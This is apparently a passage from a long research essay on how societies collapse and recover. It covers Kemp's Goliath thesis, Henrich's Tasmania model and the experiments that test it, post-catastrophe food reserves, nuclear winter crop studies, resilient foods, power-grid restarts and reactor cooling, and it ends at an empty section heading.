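In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp tries to tell the history of collapse from ordinary people's point of view. He calls large hierarchical societies "Goliaths" and defines them as groups of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labor. According to Wismayer's *Humanity's Endgame*, Kemp traces Goliaths to food that rulers can seize and store, weapons that a few people can monopolize, and land that is hard to leave. Kemp argues that Goliaths undermine themselves, and that many of their subjects had little to lose when they fell.

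The Tyee (2025) reports one of Kemp's main examples, his claim that people ate better and grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell. Skeletons support the claim about height. Book and Sword's *The Key Question in the Fall of the Roman Empire* presents a chart in which average heights were lowest while Rome was dominant and rose sharply after about 400. It treats this as evidence that something went badly wrong with health under Roman rule.

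But height is a poor measure of whether life got better. In 2019 Willem Jongman and colleagues confirmed that Romans became shorter as the population grew, but also found that their diets improved. They blamed disease for the decline in height, since it spreads more easily in crowded cities and along trade routes. On that view, people grew taller after the empire fell mainly because there were fewer of them and they lived farther apart. Devereaux adds that rich Romans often chose cremation, so the surviving skeletons may come disproportionately from the poor. He thinks most other archaeological evidence points to a lower standard of living after the fall.

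Judging a collapse by how its survivors fared can also mislead. English laborers were better paid after the Black Death because so many others had died. Survivors' wages could also rise after a modern catastrophe that left equipment intact, but we could not conclude from this whether the catastrophe was worth the lives lost.

One critic quoted in Book Marks' *Goliath's Curse* notes that Kemp admits the early part of his book involves much educated guesswork, and thinks his argument weakens badly later on. In *'Goliath's Curse'*, Ted Trainer (2026) accepts much of the history but complains that Kemp doesn't identify the path societies now need to take. The book's most useful point for the study of recovery is that rebuilding a state and improving most people's lives are separate achievements. Survivors with stored grain and salvaged guns would meet at least two of Kemp's three conditions for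 domination, so a recovered society could be harsh.

### How far the past is a guide

Past collapses were regional, and outsiders helped in nearly every recovery. The Greeks borrowed an alphabet, western Europe relearned astronomy from Arabic books, and Maya writing survived in the north. After a worldwide collapse there might be no intact neighbor to learn from, unless a remote country such as New Zealand escaped the worst of the damage. Past recoveries were therefore probably faster than a recovery without outside help would be, so estimates for a worldwide collapse also need other evidence.

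No society has lost industry and rebuilt it without outside help. Cities bombed in the Second World War recovered quickly, but undamaged regions and other countries supplied them. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world, and writing in at least three, which suggests that people would probably develop them again. But industrialization began only once, in Britain, and spread from there.

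The largest known loss of population happened in the Americas after 1492, when disease, war and forced labor killed perhaps 90% of the people over a century or more. That death rate is closer than the Black Death's to the rates in Parfit's comparison. But Europeans took over much of the land and brought their own crops, animals and governments, so the case can't show what the survivors would have built alone.

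People also depend on distant suppliers far more than they did in the past. In most earlier societies, at least three-quarters of people worked on the land. A Maya farmer whose king had fled could save seed and plant again the next year. Today about a quarter of the world's workers farm, and only one or two in a hundred do in some rich countries. Many of these farmers rely on bought seed, fuel and fertilizer. Weapons are also far more destructive. A medieval army could burn a city and the crops around it, but today's stockpiles contain about 10,000 nuclear warheads by Kemp's count. In a 2019 article for the BBC, he compared civilization to a ladder whose lower rungs fall away as people climb, so a fall from higher up is more likely to be fatal. *Goliath's Curse* (Penguin, 2025) summarizes his view that the next collapse will probably be global, fast and irreversible.

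Ord argues in *The Precipice* that rebuilding has probably become easier. Survivors would still have domesticated plants and animals, and could take iron from ruins instead of smelting it from ore. Books and tools would be scattered across the world, and people would know that an advanced civilization is possible. Only a few dozen clerks knew Linear B, and it was lost with them. Today most adults can read, and libraries on every inhabited continent hold copies of the same textbooks. A plague that killed 99% of people at random would still leave tens of millions of readers.

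A modern society's dependence on industry makes the first years after a collapse more dangerous and could make the initial fall much deeper. Stored knowledge would help mostly later, once survivors had enough food to spare some people for study and experiment. A modern society could therefore fall further than Rome did and still rebuild faster, as long as enough people lived through the first years and kept teaching their children to read.

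The historical cases support Ord on knowledge that many people hold or that survives in several places, but they are less encouraging about skills that need large markets. Roman Britain's potters stopped using the wheel because they had few customers, even though they could have seen from old pots in any ruined town that it existed. Survivors with a complete engineering library might likewise be unable to support a single factory until their population and trade had grown.

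## Whether small populations lose skills: theory, experiments and field data

A craft can die out when it has too few customers. Some anthropologists think people can also lose skills they still need, because a small population has too few good practitioners to learn from. If so, survivors of a catastrophe might go on losing technology for generations. The best-known example is Tasmania.

### What happened in Tasmania

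People walked to Tasmania from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, reports that Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tools when Europeans arrived. Aboriginal Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, nets and sewn bark canoes.

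Some of the missing tools appear in older Tasmanian sites. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the record about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappear about 3,800 years ago, although fish had probably supplied a fifth of the islanders' meat. The islanders may also have stopped making warm, fitted clothing, which they had probably made with bone tools. Their stone tools, however, improved slightly.

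### Henrich's model

Henrich argues that Tasmanians lost skills because the sea left them with fewer people to learn from. In his model, everyone in a new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one. Most learners end up less skilled than that person, but a few do better through luck or a useful mistake, and the next generation copies the best of them.

Two numbers describe how hard a skill is to copy. The first, α, is how far the most common result falls below the expert's. The second, β, is how much learners' results vary. A large β helps because it makes someone more likely to surpass the expert.

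The results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. Its average is 0.577β above its peak, so the average learner ends up α − 0.577β below the expert. Among N people, the expert is on average β ln N above the mean. Average skill therefore changes each generation by the expert's lead minus the loss in copying:

Δz = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Skill holds steady when this equals zero, which gives a critical number of learners:

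N* = e^(α/β − 0.577).

If α/β is 7, N* is e^6.423, or about 620 learners. An easier skill with a ratio of 5 needs about 83, and a harder one with a ratio of 9 needs about 4,550. A shrinking population can therefore lose its hardest skills while its easier ones keep improving, which would fit Tasmania, where stone tools improved and bone tools disappeared.

N includes only the people who learn a skill from one another. Henrich starts with about 4,000 Tasmanians, then leaves out children, older people and the sex that did not do the task, to get an N of about 800. At the same ratio, 620 learners would mean a total population of about 3,100.

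The slow decline of Tasmania's bone tools is a problem for this explanation. The equation can also be written as Δz = β ln(N/N*), so a group with 300 learners that needs 620 loses about 0.7β per generation. That is more than half the standard deviation in skill between people, and would ruin a craft within a century or two. The bone tools declined over more than 4,000 years. Either the population was only slightly smaller than it needed to be, or people gradually switched to simpler tools that were easier to copy. Henrich's own account is closer to the second possibility.

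Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, doubt that people in small societies seek out the best teacher. They cite fieldwork suggesting that children learn mostly from their parents. In their simulations, population size had no effect on skill if learners copied only their parents or followed the most common practice.

Henrich had already considered the case where people copy the expert a share p of the time and their parents otherwise. This multiplies the whole equation by p, so skill changes more slowly but the critical number stays the same. This result holds only if children lose no skill, on average, when they copy their parents. If they lose as much as they would when copying an expert, the change becomes −α + β(0.577 + p ln N). With p at one half and α/β at 7, the critical number rises from about 620 to 380,000.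 The model's thresholds are too sensitive to how people learn to serve as estimates of how many survivors a craft needs.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people usually learn the basics from their parents and later copy others who do better. For example, Aka boys in central Africa learn from great elephant hunters. This makes it plausible that some people copy experts, but it doesn't show that everyone finds the best one.

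Vaesen and colleagues also point out that people can practise more, or accept a small loss. A village whose net catch falls from 100 fish a day to 90 has little reason to give up nets. Henrich and colleagues answer that losing some skills makes a whole tool useless. For example, people who forget how to make bowstrings can't use their bows.

### Loss or adaptation

Other researchers think the Tasmanians dropped tools and foods that were no longer worth the effort. Seals and seabirds may have been better food than fish, and grease and ochre may have protected people from the weather better than clothing did. One archaeologist suggests that the fish bones at Rocky Cape came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case the islanders may never have fished. But seal bones continue in the record after fish bones stop, which counts against this explanation.

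Henrich answers by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which is farther from the equator and has similar cold winds. Like the Tasmanians, its people hunted seals and gathered shellfish, but they also had bows, fishing nets, sewn capes and good canoes. Making one of their bone-tipped arrows took 14 steps and seven tools. There were at least twice as many of them as Tasmanians, and they had contact with groups to the north. The comparison makes it hard to argue that such tools were useless on a cold coast. It can't show that Tasmanians once had all of them, and archaeological evidence would be scarce because wood, skins and fiber rarely survive for thousands of years.

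*Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019) cites a review that argues against an overall decline in Tasmanian technology. The review found that Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but later made more complex things, including canoes and clothes. This would be the opposite of what Henrich predicted. The loss of bone tools is well established, but its cause is uncertain.

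Canoes are a clearer case of people losing something useful, because islanders have obvious reasons to want them. In 1912 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described how people on the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu, had lost the skill to make seagoing canoes. They had only flimsy bamboo craft that were useless for fishing. The people of Mangareva, whose voyages the settlers of Pitcairn and Henderson had depended on, also went from seagoing canoes to rafts. Neither place lacked raw materials, but Rivers's evidence is too thin to show whether a small population caused the loss.

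### Laboratory tests

In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues tested the idea with a computer game. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, 366 male students played in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16, after seeing how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complex but more rewarding fishing net. In each of 15 rounds, players made one of the two. They could see the other members' scores and choose one person's work to study.

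Larger groups were better at keeping and improving both tools. By the last round, nobody was making the net in 8 of the 15 groups of two, 5 of the 12 groups of four, 2 of the 12 groups of eight and 1 of the 12 groups of 16.

Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalyzed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse, reasoning that with so many members, even more of these groups should have kept the net. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, estimated that a player working alone would have a 20% chance of making the net. If every player had that chance independently, about 9.6, 4.9, 2.0 and 0.3 groups of the four sizes, from smallest to largest, would have no net-maker, which is close to the observed numbers.

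This answers the criticism but also suggests a simpler explanation than Henrich's. Individuals in large groups were not significantly more likely to make the net. Large groups kept it mainly because they had more members who might make one, just as a town with ten blacksmiths was likely to have one left after the plague.

In 2014 Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues arranged students in chains of ten "generations", in which each student could learn from either one or five members of the previous generation. On an image-editing task, performance improved over the generations when students had five teachers, but not when they had one. A second experiment began with trained experts and tested how well later students could tie a set of knots. Skill declined in both kinds of chain, but faster in those with one teacher per student.

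Fay and colleagues got the opposite result with paper planes. They had 543 students build planes over eight generations, after studying planes by one, two or four members of the previous generation. Flight distance rose by 1.21 meters when students studied one person's planes and by 0.22 meters when they studied two people's, but fell by 0.23 meters when they studied four people's. People who built eight planes by themselves improved by 1.38 meters.

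The larger groups had started with better planes to copy, but their members copied less accurately. Fay and colleagues suggest that studying several planes overloaded their memory. In the experiments that favored larger groups, learners could pick out the best work and ignore the rest.

The knot experiment is the closest parallel to the survivors' situation, because it began with experts and measured what their successors lost. Paper planes are easy to make and to improve by trial and error, so experiments with them reveal little about skills such as surgery. But Fay's result shows that having more people is not enough if learners can't tell whom to copy or lack the time to study properly.

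### Tools in real societies

Islands are a good place to look for the same effect outside the laboratory, because the sea limits contact. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared the fishing and shellfishing tools of ten Pacific island societies around the time Europeans arrived. Larger populations had more kinds of tools, and their tools had more parts. Malekula, with about 1,100 people in the data, had 13 kinds of tools, while Hawaii, with 250 times as many people, had 71.

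The sample has only ten societies, and the relationship between population and kinds of tools is loose. Yap had 43 kinds of tools and about 4,800 people, while the Trobriand Islands had 19 kinds and about 8,000 people. Larger populations could also be a result of better tools, because better fishing tools can feed more people. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (Read, 2012) rejected the link for Oceania, Tasmania and the Arctic.

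Studies of hunter-gatherers have mostly found no link between population size and tool complexity. Under the alternative risk hypothesis, people make more elaborate tools where failing to get food would be more dangerous. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2019) favors this explanation on the grounds that extra parts make a tool more efficient. It also argues that Henrich's model works only with implausibly high levels of skill.

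Henrich and colleagues reply that most of these studies measured the wrong populations. One dataset treats nine Shoshone groups in western North America as separate populations, though Shoshone groups intermarried and held rituals together. The headcounts are also doubtful. When Henrich and colleagues checked 15 western North American groups against an older review, only one figure matched. For the Yokuts of the northern foothills, the dataset lists 360 people and the review lists 3,900.

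With errors that large, a study could easily miss a real effect. But if researchers can't measure how many people shared knowledge, data on hunter-gatherers can't support Henrich's model either.

The evidence from farmers and herders is more favorable to Henrich's model. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) studied 40 such societies and found that larger populations had more tools and more complex ones, even after allowing for the risk of food shortages. Collard later co-wrote the critique of the model, so he was not trying to defend it. Larger farming populations can also support more specialists, which might explain the link even if population size does not affect learning. Either way, a much smaller population of survivors would probably make fewer kinds of tools.

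### Well-equipped people who starved

Henrich's 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* uses stranded European explorers to show how much people depend on local knowledge. In 1845 Sir John Franklin sailed into the Canadian Arctic with two ships and about three years of food. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island, and all 129 men died. Inuit families had lived in the area for centuries, hunting seals at breathing holes, wearing caribou skins and building snow houses. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903, learned from the Inuit and left in good health.

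Franklin's stores gave his men time to learn to feed themselves, but they never did. Their numbers were also a problem. The Inuit lived in small, scattered groups, and the land might not have fed more than 100 newcomers in one place even if they had been good hunters.

The explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died at Cooper Creek in inland Australia in 1861, although the Yandruwandha people were feeding themselves nearby. The Yandruwandha ate nardoo, a fern that can cause a fatal vitamin deficiency unless prepared properly. Burke and Wills ate it for weeks but skipped part of the local preparation, and they grew steadily weaker. Their companion John King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived until rescuers found him.

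These men were adults, mostly fit and well equipped, and they had strong reasons to work out the answer for themselves. They failed because hunger left them little time for mistakes. Most survivors of a modern collapse would know their surroundings better, but city dwellers who have never grown food could be almost as helpless. In many places, no one who lives off the land is left to teach them.

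### What would be different after a modern collapse

Writing would help most against a slow decline like the one in Henrich's model, where losses build up because each generation copies the last one's work, mistakes included. A student with a book could return to the original instructions even after a century of bad practice. Good manuals would also make skills easier to copy. If they lowered α/β from 9 to 7, the critical number of learners would fall from about 4,550 to 620. Manuals would help less if they also made everyone's results more alike, because that would reduce β.

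Instructions are not always enough, even for a small task. *Using Experimental Research Designs to Explore the Scope of Cumulative Culture* describes an experiment in which people tried to learn knots from a finished example, from an example with pictures of the steps, or with help from someone who had mastered them. Having a teacher helped only with the most complex knot.

Industrial work also depends on details that nobody thinks to record. The United States made a secret material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, until 1989. When engineers tried to make it again in the 2000s, most of the experienced staff had gone and the records were incomplete. The engineers eventually discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity that the original workers hadn't known was important. Recovering the process took years, even with plenty of money and a working economy. Knowledge archives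 would have the same kind of gaps.

Surviving machines would show people what is possible, and many could be taken apart and measured. But a finished object often doesn't show how it was made. In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, players who saw which resources to combine could easily reproduce an item, while those who saw only part of this information had to work out the missing steps. Henrich and colleagues report that weavers in Tonga, who were already skilled, have begun to reconstruct a lost technique from a tattered museum piece. Similarly, someone who can forge iron might learn a lot from an old plow but very little from a computer chip.

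Contact between groups can restore a skill that one of them has lost. In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Inuit of far northwestern Greenland, who numbered perhaps 200, and killed many of the older people. The survivors stopped making kayaks, bows and fishing spears, and went without them for about 40 years. They relearned these skills from Inuit who arrived from Baffin Island in the 1860s.

Modest contact between groups may be enough to preserve skills. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* simulated camps that could adopt skills from distant groups, and they kept useful skills even in periods when the population shrank, as long as they adopted skills from far away at least as fast as they lost them. In Henrich's model, ten isolated villages with 100 learners each can sustain skills with an α/β of up to about 5.2. If they all learn from one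 another, the limit rises to about 7.5. The occasional newcomer who keeps a village genetically healthy could therefore also bring back a forgotten craft, and survivors with working radios could get advice without traveling.

Common skills such as sewing, carpentry and growing vegetables would be in little danger of being lost worldwide, even if only 1% of people survived. Rare trades are more vulnerable. If one person in 10,000 practises a trade, an isolated region of a million survivors would have about 100 practitioners, and many of them might have to farm instead.

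Henrich and colleagues describe a similar loss in the ancient Levant, where a few specialists working for the elite used a wheel technique that was more efficient than making pots by hand. The technique disappeared when that elite fell, and became permanent only after many more potters had learned it.

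## Food, water and power in the first years after a catastrophe

In the first years after a collapse, most survivors would depend on what was left over from the old economy. The science writer Lewis Dartnell calls this time the "grace period" in *The Knowledge*, his guide to rebuilding civilization.

### How long the stores would last

The length of the grace period depends mainly on how many people need food. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) puts the world's food reserves at four to seven months. If a fraction d of people dies at once and the stores survive, the reserves last 1/(1 − d) times as long.

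The last column of the table assumes that a fifth of the remaining food spoils every year. This rate is only a guess. Dry grain can keep for many years in a cool, sealed silo, but it spoils much faster once damp, insects and rats get in.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Reserves last, with no spoilage | Reserves last, with a fifth spoiling each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 billion | 4–7 months | 4–7 months |
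| 50% | 4 billion | 8–14 months | 7–12 months |
| 90% | 800 million | 3.3–5.8 years | 2.5–3.7 years |
| 99% | 80 million | 33–58 years | 10–12 years |

If a catastrophe killed 99% of people instead of 90%, a tenth as many people would need feeding, but the food would last only three or four times as long because of spoilage.

The table also assumes that survivors can reach the food and agree to share it. By US government estimates, China holds about half or more of the world's stored wheat, maize and rice, so many other countries have much less than the average. Within a country, a few warehouses and ports may hold most of the stock, and whoever controls them decides who eats. If a pandemic killed half of humanity and the 4 billion survivors shared everything, the food would run out in about a year. If a tenth of the survivors seized it all, they could live on it for four to twelve years,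 depending on spoilage.

In a 2020 analysis of whether collapse could lead to extinction, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimated that leftover supplies would support billions of people for only several months to a year. She thinks armed groups would fight over the supplies until hundreds of millions of people or fewer remained, who might then have enough for up to a decade or more. She describes the calculation as very rough and its sources as poor.

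Sociologists have found that people mostly cooperate after disasters such as earthquakes. Rodriguez doubts they would after a collapse, because survivors would have no reason to expect outside help. She also argues that fighting would mostly stop once there was enough for everyone. That is less certain, since no group would know how much the others had or how good the next harvest would be. Surviving governments could ration food, as Britain did from 1940 to 1954. Rationing would prevent some of the violence but use up the stores sooner.

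Fuel would be a problem even for survivors with plenty of grain. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that the world's stored diesel would run farm machinery for about a year, leaving the gasoline for essential transport. Gasoline usually goes stale within months to a couple of years, and untreated diesel lasts only somewhat longer, so survivors could not save much of either for a harvest five years later.

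City dwellers would soon run out of tap water if the power failed, because most cities pump their water with electricity and their storage tanks often hold only about a day's supply. People could collect water from rivers and boil it or treat it with bleach, but millions doing so at once would soon run short of firewood. Untreated sewage would spread cholera and dysentery. Many people would have to leave within days, often without knowing where they could find food.

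Survivors would need the grace period to learn how to feed themselves. Rodriguez found that a popular survival handbook contained almost all the knowledge that would have saved stranded explorers such as Franklin's men, but a hungry beginner can still fail with the right instructions. Subsistence farmers, whom Rodriguez estimates at 1 to 2 billion people, are better placed. Even if only a tenth of those who survived a pandemic could keep farming, she expects that more than 50 million people would have the skills and land they needed.

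### When people die but equipment survives

A severe pandemic would leave roads, power stations and farm machinery undamaged. Rodriguez thinks that if half of humanity died this way, at least some regions would keep their food, water and power systems running, and most of the experts she interviewed agreed. Dartnell and several researchers at Princeton University were more pessimistic, because modern industries depend on parts and services from around the world. One expert told Rodriguez that some researchers expect the economy to fail if 40% of people die or stop working, though she could not find a written source for this.

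The Black Death killed a similar share of Europeans without stopping farming, but medieval farmers didn't depend on refineries or phone networks. In a modern pandemic, fear could do as much damage as disease. Moersdorf and colleagues point out that the power grid could fail if workers in critical industries were too afraid to come to work.

Survivors would need to run only part of the infrastructure. A region that lost 90% of its people might need only one of its ten power stations and could bring the remaining staff together there, but they would have to do so before pipes froze, basements flooded and machines rusted. An operator from one station might not be able to run another safely. The main task after a pandemic would therefore be to match skilled people with machines, which would be much easier if radios and some form of local government still worked.

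### When sunlight fails

A nuclear war could cause famine in countries that were not bombed. Burning cities would produce soot, and if the fires were intense enough, some of it would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes smoke out of the air. Sunlight would warm the soot, making it rise higher, and it could stay there for years and cool the ground below.

In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how much food each country would have after wars of different sizes. They measured soot in teragrams (Tg), or millions of tonnes. The last column below shows how many people would have no food by the end of the second year.

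| Soot | Weapons in the scenario | Direct deaths | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first three scenarios represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the last represents a war between Russia and the United States and its allies. In the 150 Tg case, calories from the main crops fall by about 90% three to four years after the war. The grace period would have to last well beyond that, because the cooling continues for about a decade.

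For these figures, Xia's team assumed that countries would stop trading food, use up their stores in the first year and switch half of their livestock's grain to people. They also assumed that each country would give as many people as possible enough to live on and give the rest nothing. Many of the deaths would therefore result from political decisions. If people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world, there would be enough for everyone even after the 47 Tg war. But the team did not count the effects of losing fuel and fertilizer, which would reduce harvests further.

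Other crop models give similar results. Blouin, Rivers and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic crop relocation could substantially mitigate nuclear winter yield losses*, found that calorie production would fall by 23% with 16 Tg of soot, 53% with 47 Tg and 85% with 150 Tg. PreventionWeb reports that another team, which modeled only maize, found losses of 7% in a regional war and 80% in a global one. Blouin and colleagues also calculated that in the 150 Tg case, farmers could raise production from about 15% of normal to 30% by changing which crops they grew where, mostly by planting hardy ones such as rapeseed. They would need to get the right seed in time.

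*Crop yields under simulated nuclear winter* (Blouin, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) reports the first test of these models against real plants grown in dim light and low temperatures. The team grew wheat, canola and potatoes in chambers. In the chamber that imitated the tropics, wheat yielded 2.1 to 2.3 tonnes per hectare, about 60% of the world average. In the temperate chamber, the wheat stems fell over under their own weight. The team still recovered 0.6 to 2.8 tonnes per hectare by hand, but a combine harvester would have picked up much less. The yields are uncertain because the experiment used only a few pots, but the fallen stems revealed a kind of crop failure that the models leave out.

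All these estimates assume a given amount of soot, and that amount is the most disputed part of the science. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found large uncertainties about how much of a modern city would burn, how much soot it would produce and how high the soot would rise. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the war assumed in the 150 Tg estimate.

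*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes a split between scientists at universities and civilian agencies, who mostly expect severe cooling, and scientists at US nuclear weapons laboratories, who mostly doubt it. In 2018, a Los Alamos team simulated a city fire and concluded that little soot would reach the stratosphere. Supporters of the nuclear winter theory objected that the team had assumed too little fuel. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interest in nuclear weapons affects their judgment, but acknowledges that some of their criticism is fair. A United Nations panel plans to report on the subject in 2027. Until the soot question is settled, the 150 Tg figures are best read as a worst case.

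Large volcanic eruptions also block sunlight, with sulfur droplets instead of soot. After Tambora erupted in Indonesia in 1815, summer frosts ruined harvests in New England and parts of Europe. A much larger eruption could cause worldwide famine, but it would leave most factories and power lines intact, so people would have more ways to respond than after a nuclear war.

### Farming without electricity, fertilizer or fuel

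Industry could also shut down even if the weather stayed normal. Moersdorf and colleagues consider four possible causes: high-altitude nuclear explosions, whose electromagnetic pulse can destroy electronics; an extreme solar storm; coordinated cyberattacks; and a pandemic that keeps workers at home.

They first used worldwide data to estimate how the yields of four major crops depend on fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation, machinery and climate. They then modeled the loss of most inputs that depend on industry. In this scenario, farmers still have fuel for their machines and about a tenth of the usual fertilizer and pesticide in the first year. From the second year, they have only draft animals and manure from those animals.

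| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |

Places that use the most industrial inputs would lose the most crop yield. Average losses would eventually reach about 48% in North America and could reach 75% in parts of central Europe, but would be only about 26% in Africa. *Agricultural input shocks affect crop yields more in the high-yielding areas* came to a similar conclusion in 2023. Poorer farmers would lose less mainly because their yields are already low.

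Moersdorf and colleagues think the real losses would probably be larger than their model estimates, and an earlier study had estimated a 60% drop, to preindustrial yields. Their model leaves out seed, for example, although most maize grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy every year, and seed saved from hybrids usually does worse. It also assumes enough plows and harnesses are available. At the model's rate of one animal for every five hectares, the world's roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland would need about 300 million working cattle. The world has well over a billion cattle, but most have never done draft work, and hungry people might eat them before they could be trained.

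A harvest cut in half could still feed far more than half of humanity. Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013 that people eat only 55% of the calories in the world's crops directly, and that most of the rest goes to animals. If people stopped feeding crops to livestock, half a normal harvest would supply nearly as many crop calories as they now eat directly. The harder problem would be moving the food to cities without fuel.

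*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) compares how a nuclear winter and a loss of infrastructure would affect food trade, assuming that each country's exports shrink in proportion to its yields. In a nuclear winter caused by 37 Tg of soot, most countries would lose 50% to 100% of their food imports, because the main exporters are in the regions that would cool the most. After a loss of infrastructure, most would lose 25% to 50%. This last estimate is probably too low, since the model does not account for ports without power, ships without fuel or governments that ban exports.

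The worst case combines a nuclear winter with the loss of industry. *Cropland expansion in a nuclear winter with loss of industry* (Monteiro, Hinge et al., 2025) estimates how much food people could grow with draft animals and no fertilizer after a war that produced 150 Tg of soot. Animals could work more than 700 million hectares of existing cropland and another 120 million hectares of new land, mostly in the tropics. Over seven years, this land would produce 8.3 billion tons of wheat, a quarter of which would feed the animals. The harvest would eventually contain enough calories to meet 80% of human needs, but only 30% without trade and after feeding the animals. That would still feed more than 2 billion people, if they survived the first bad years and lived in countries that could grow enough food.

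### Resilient foods

Some researchers want to prepare "resilient foods", which people could produce even if normal farming failed. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a US nonprofit, has done much of this work. Its proposals include seaweed grown on ropes, sugar made from wood in converted paper mills, protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, and protein pressed from leaves. *Resilient Foods for Preventing Global Famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025) reviews these options and stresses how much depends on scaling them up quickly and keeping trade open.

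Food reserves for the whole population would last only four to seven months, while a new factory normally takes years to build. The United States has larger reserves than most countries. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) examines whether the country could replace all its crops without foreign trade, and argues that its reserves would give it more time to build up other food sources. But the study assumes that the disaster affects only farming and leaves the population, power grid and factories unharmed.

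This assumption is the main reason to doubt that resilient foods would work after a collapse. Bacterial protein needs gas, steel tanks and steady power, and a paper mill needs spare parts and chemicals. Moersdorf and colleagues, several of whom work with ALLFED, acknowledge that most of these solutions depend on industry. Xia's team considered the foods potentially lifesaving but thought it would be hard to make all the necessary changes in time to help in the second year of a nuclear winter.

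Industrial foods are therefore most promising in a volcanic winter, or in a nuclear winter in a country far from the war. Seaweed and leaf protein are more promising if industry fails, since villagers could produce them with simple equipment. However, the villagers would have to learn how, and they would need other food in the meantime. Running trials and stockpiling equipment beforehand could make both kinds of food more useful, because a country with no working production plant at the start would have to solve every technical problem during a famine.

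### Restarting a power grid

When a grid fails, water pumps, fuel pumps, refrigerators, card payments and phone masts soon stop, though batteries and generators keep some of them going for hours or days. *Review on modeling the societal impact of infrastructure disruptions due to disasters* (2024) notes that connections between these systems let them serve large populations efficiently but also increase the risk of widespread failure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a failure does not necessarily spread through these connections, because backup equipment and emergency services may contain it.

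Restarting a grid is difficult because most large power stations need electricity to start. Engineers call the procedure a black start:

1. They begin with a station that can start by itself, such as a hydroelectric dam or a gas turbine with a diesel generator.
2. They send its power along a cleared line to a larger station, which uses it to run pumps, fans and controls.
3. They reconnect customers in small blocks. If they add too many at once, the generators slow down and the grid fails again.
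4. They match the timing of neighboring restarted areas and join them together.

Spain and Portugal restored almost all their power within a day of the blackout of April 28, 2025, helped by hydroelectric dams and by electricity from France and Morocco. Their equipment was undamaged, their staff were at work, and their phones and fuel supplies had failed for only a few hours. After a worldwide collapse, neighboring countries might have no power to send. Delays would make restarting the grid harder, because the batteries that operate substation switches usually last only hours to a few days. Once the batteries ran out, crews would have to bring generators to each site or work the switches by hand.

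Damage to large transformers, which raise and lower voltages on long-distance lines, would be worse. Manufacturers build many of them to order, and Moersdorf and colleagues report that each takes 12 to 24 months to make. That estimate assumes a working factory with supplies of copper, special steel and electricity. If most of the world's transformers failed together, survivors would probably have to do without national grids for many years and build small ones around dams, solar panels or wind turbines. A small grid could still pump water and mill grain for a town.

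### Nuclear plants without power or staff

About 440 civilian nuclear reactors operate worldwide. In an emergency, their control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat as radioactive atoms decay. A day later, a large reactor still gives off about 0.5% of its full heat output, enough to boil away about 20 tonnes of water an hour. Most plants rely on electric pumps to remove this heat. If the grid fails, they switch to diesel generators, which typically have enough fuel for about a week.

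In 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima nuclear plant's connection to the grid, and a tsunami flooded most of its backup generators. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down within days. Pools of used fuel also need water, though workers usually have longer to refill them. Some newer reactors can cool themselves for three days without power or staff, but they eventually need more water too.

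Reactor fuel gives off less heat the longer a reactor has been shut down, so early warning would help. Operators who saw a pandemic coming could shut their reactors down weeks before they ran out of staff or diesel. They might not have time to do this before a sudden war or solar storm. Rodriguez says she does not have a good sense of how likely the safety systems are to fail, but thinks at least some reactors would plausibly melt down after a large nuclear war.

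She expects meltdowns to add to the death toll but not to threaten human survival. The Chernobyl accident contaminated less than 60,000 square miles, and only a small part of that was deadly. Australia covers almost 3 million square miles and has one reactor. Radiation would hinder recovery more in Europe, Japan and the eastern United States, where survivors might have to abandon good farmland, or farm it and accept more cancer.

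### Islands and refuges

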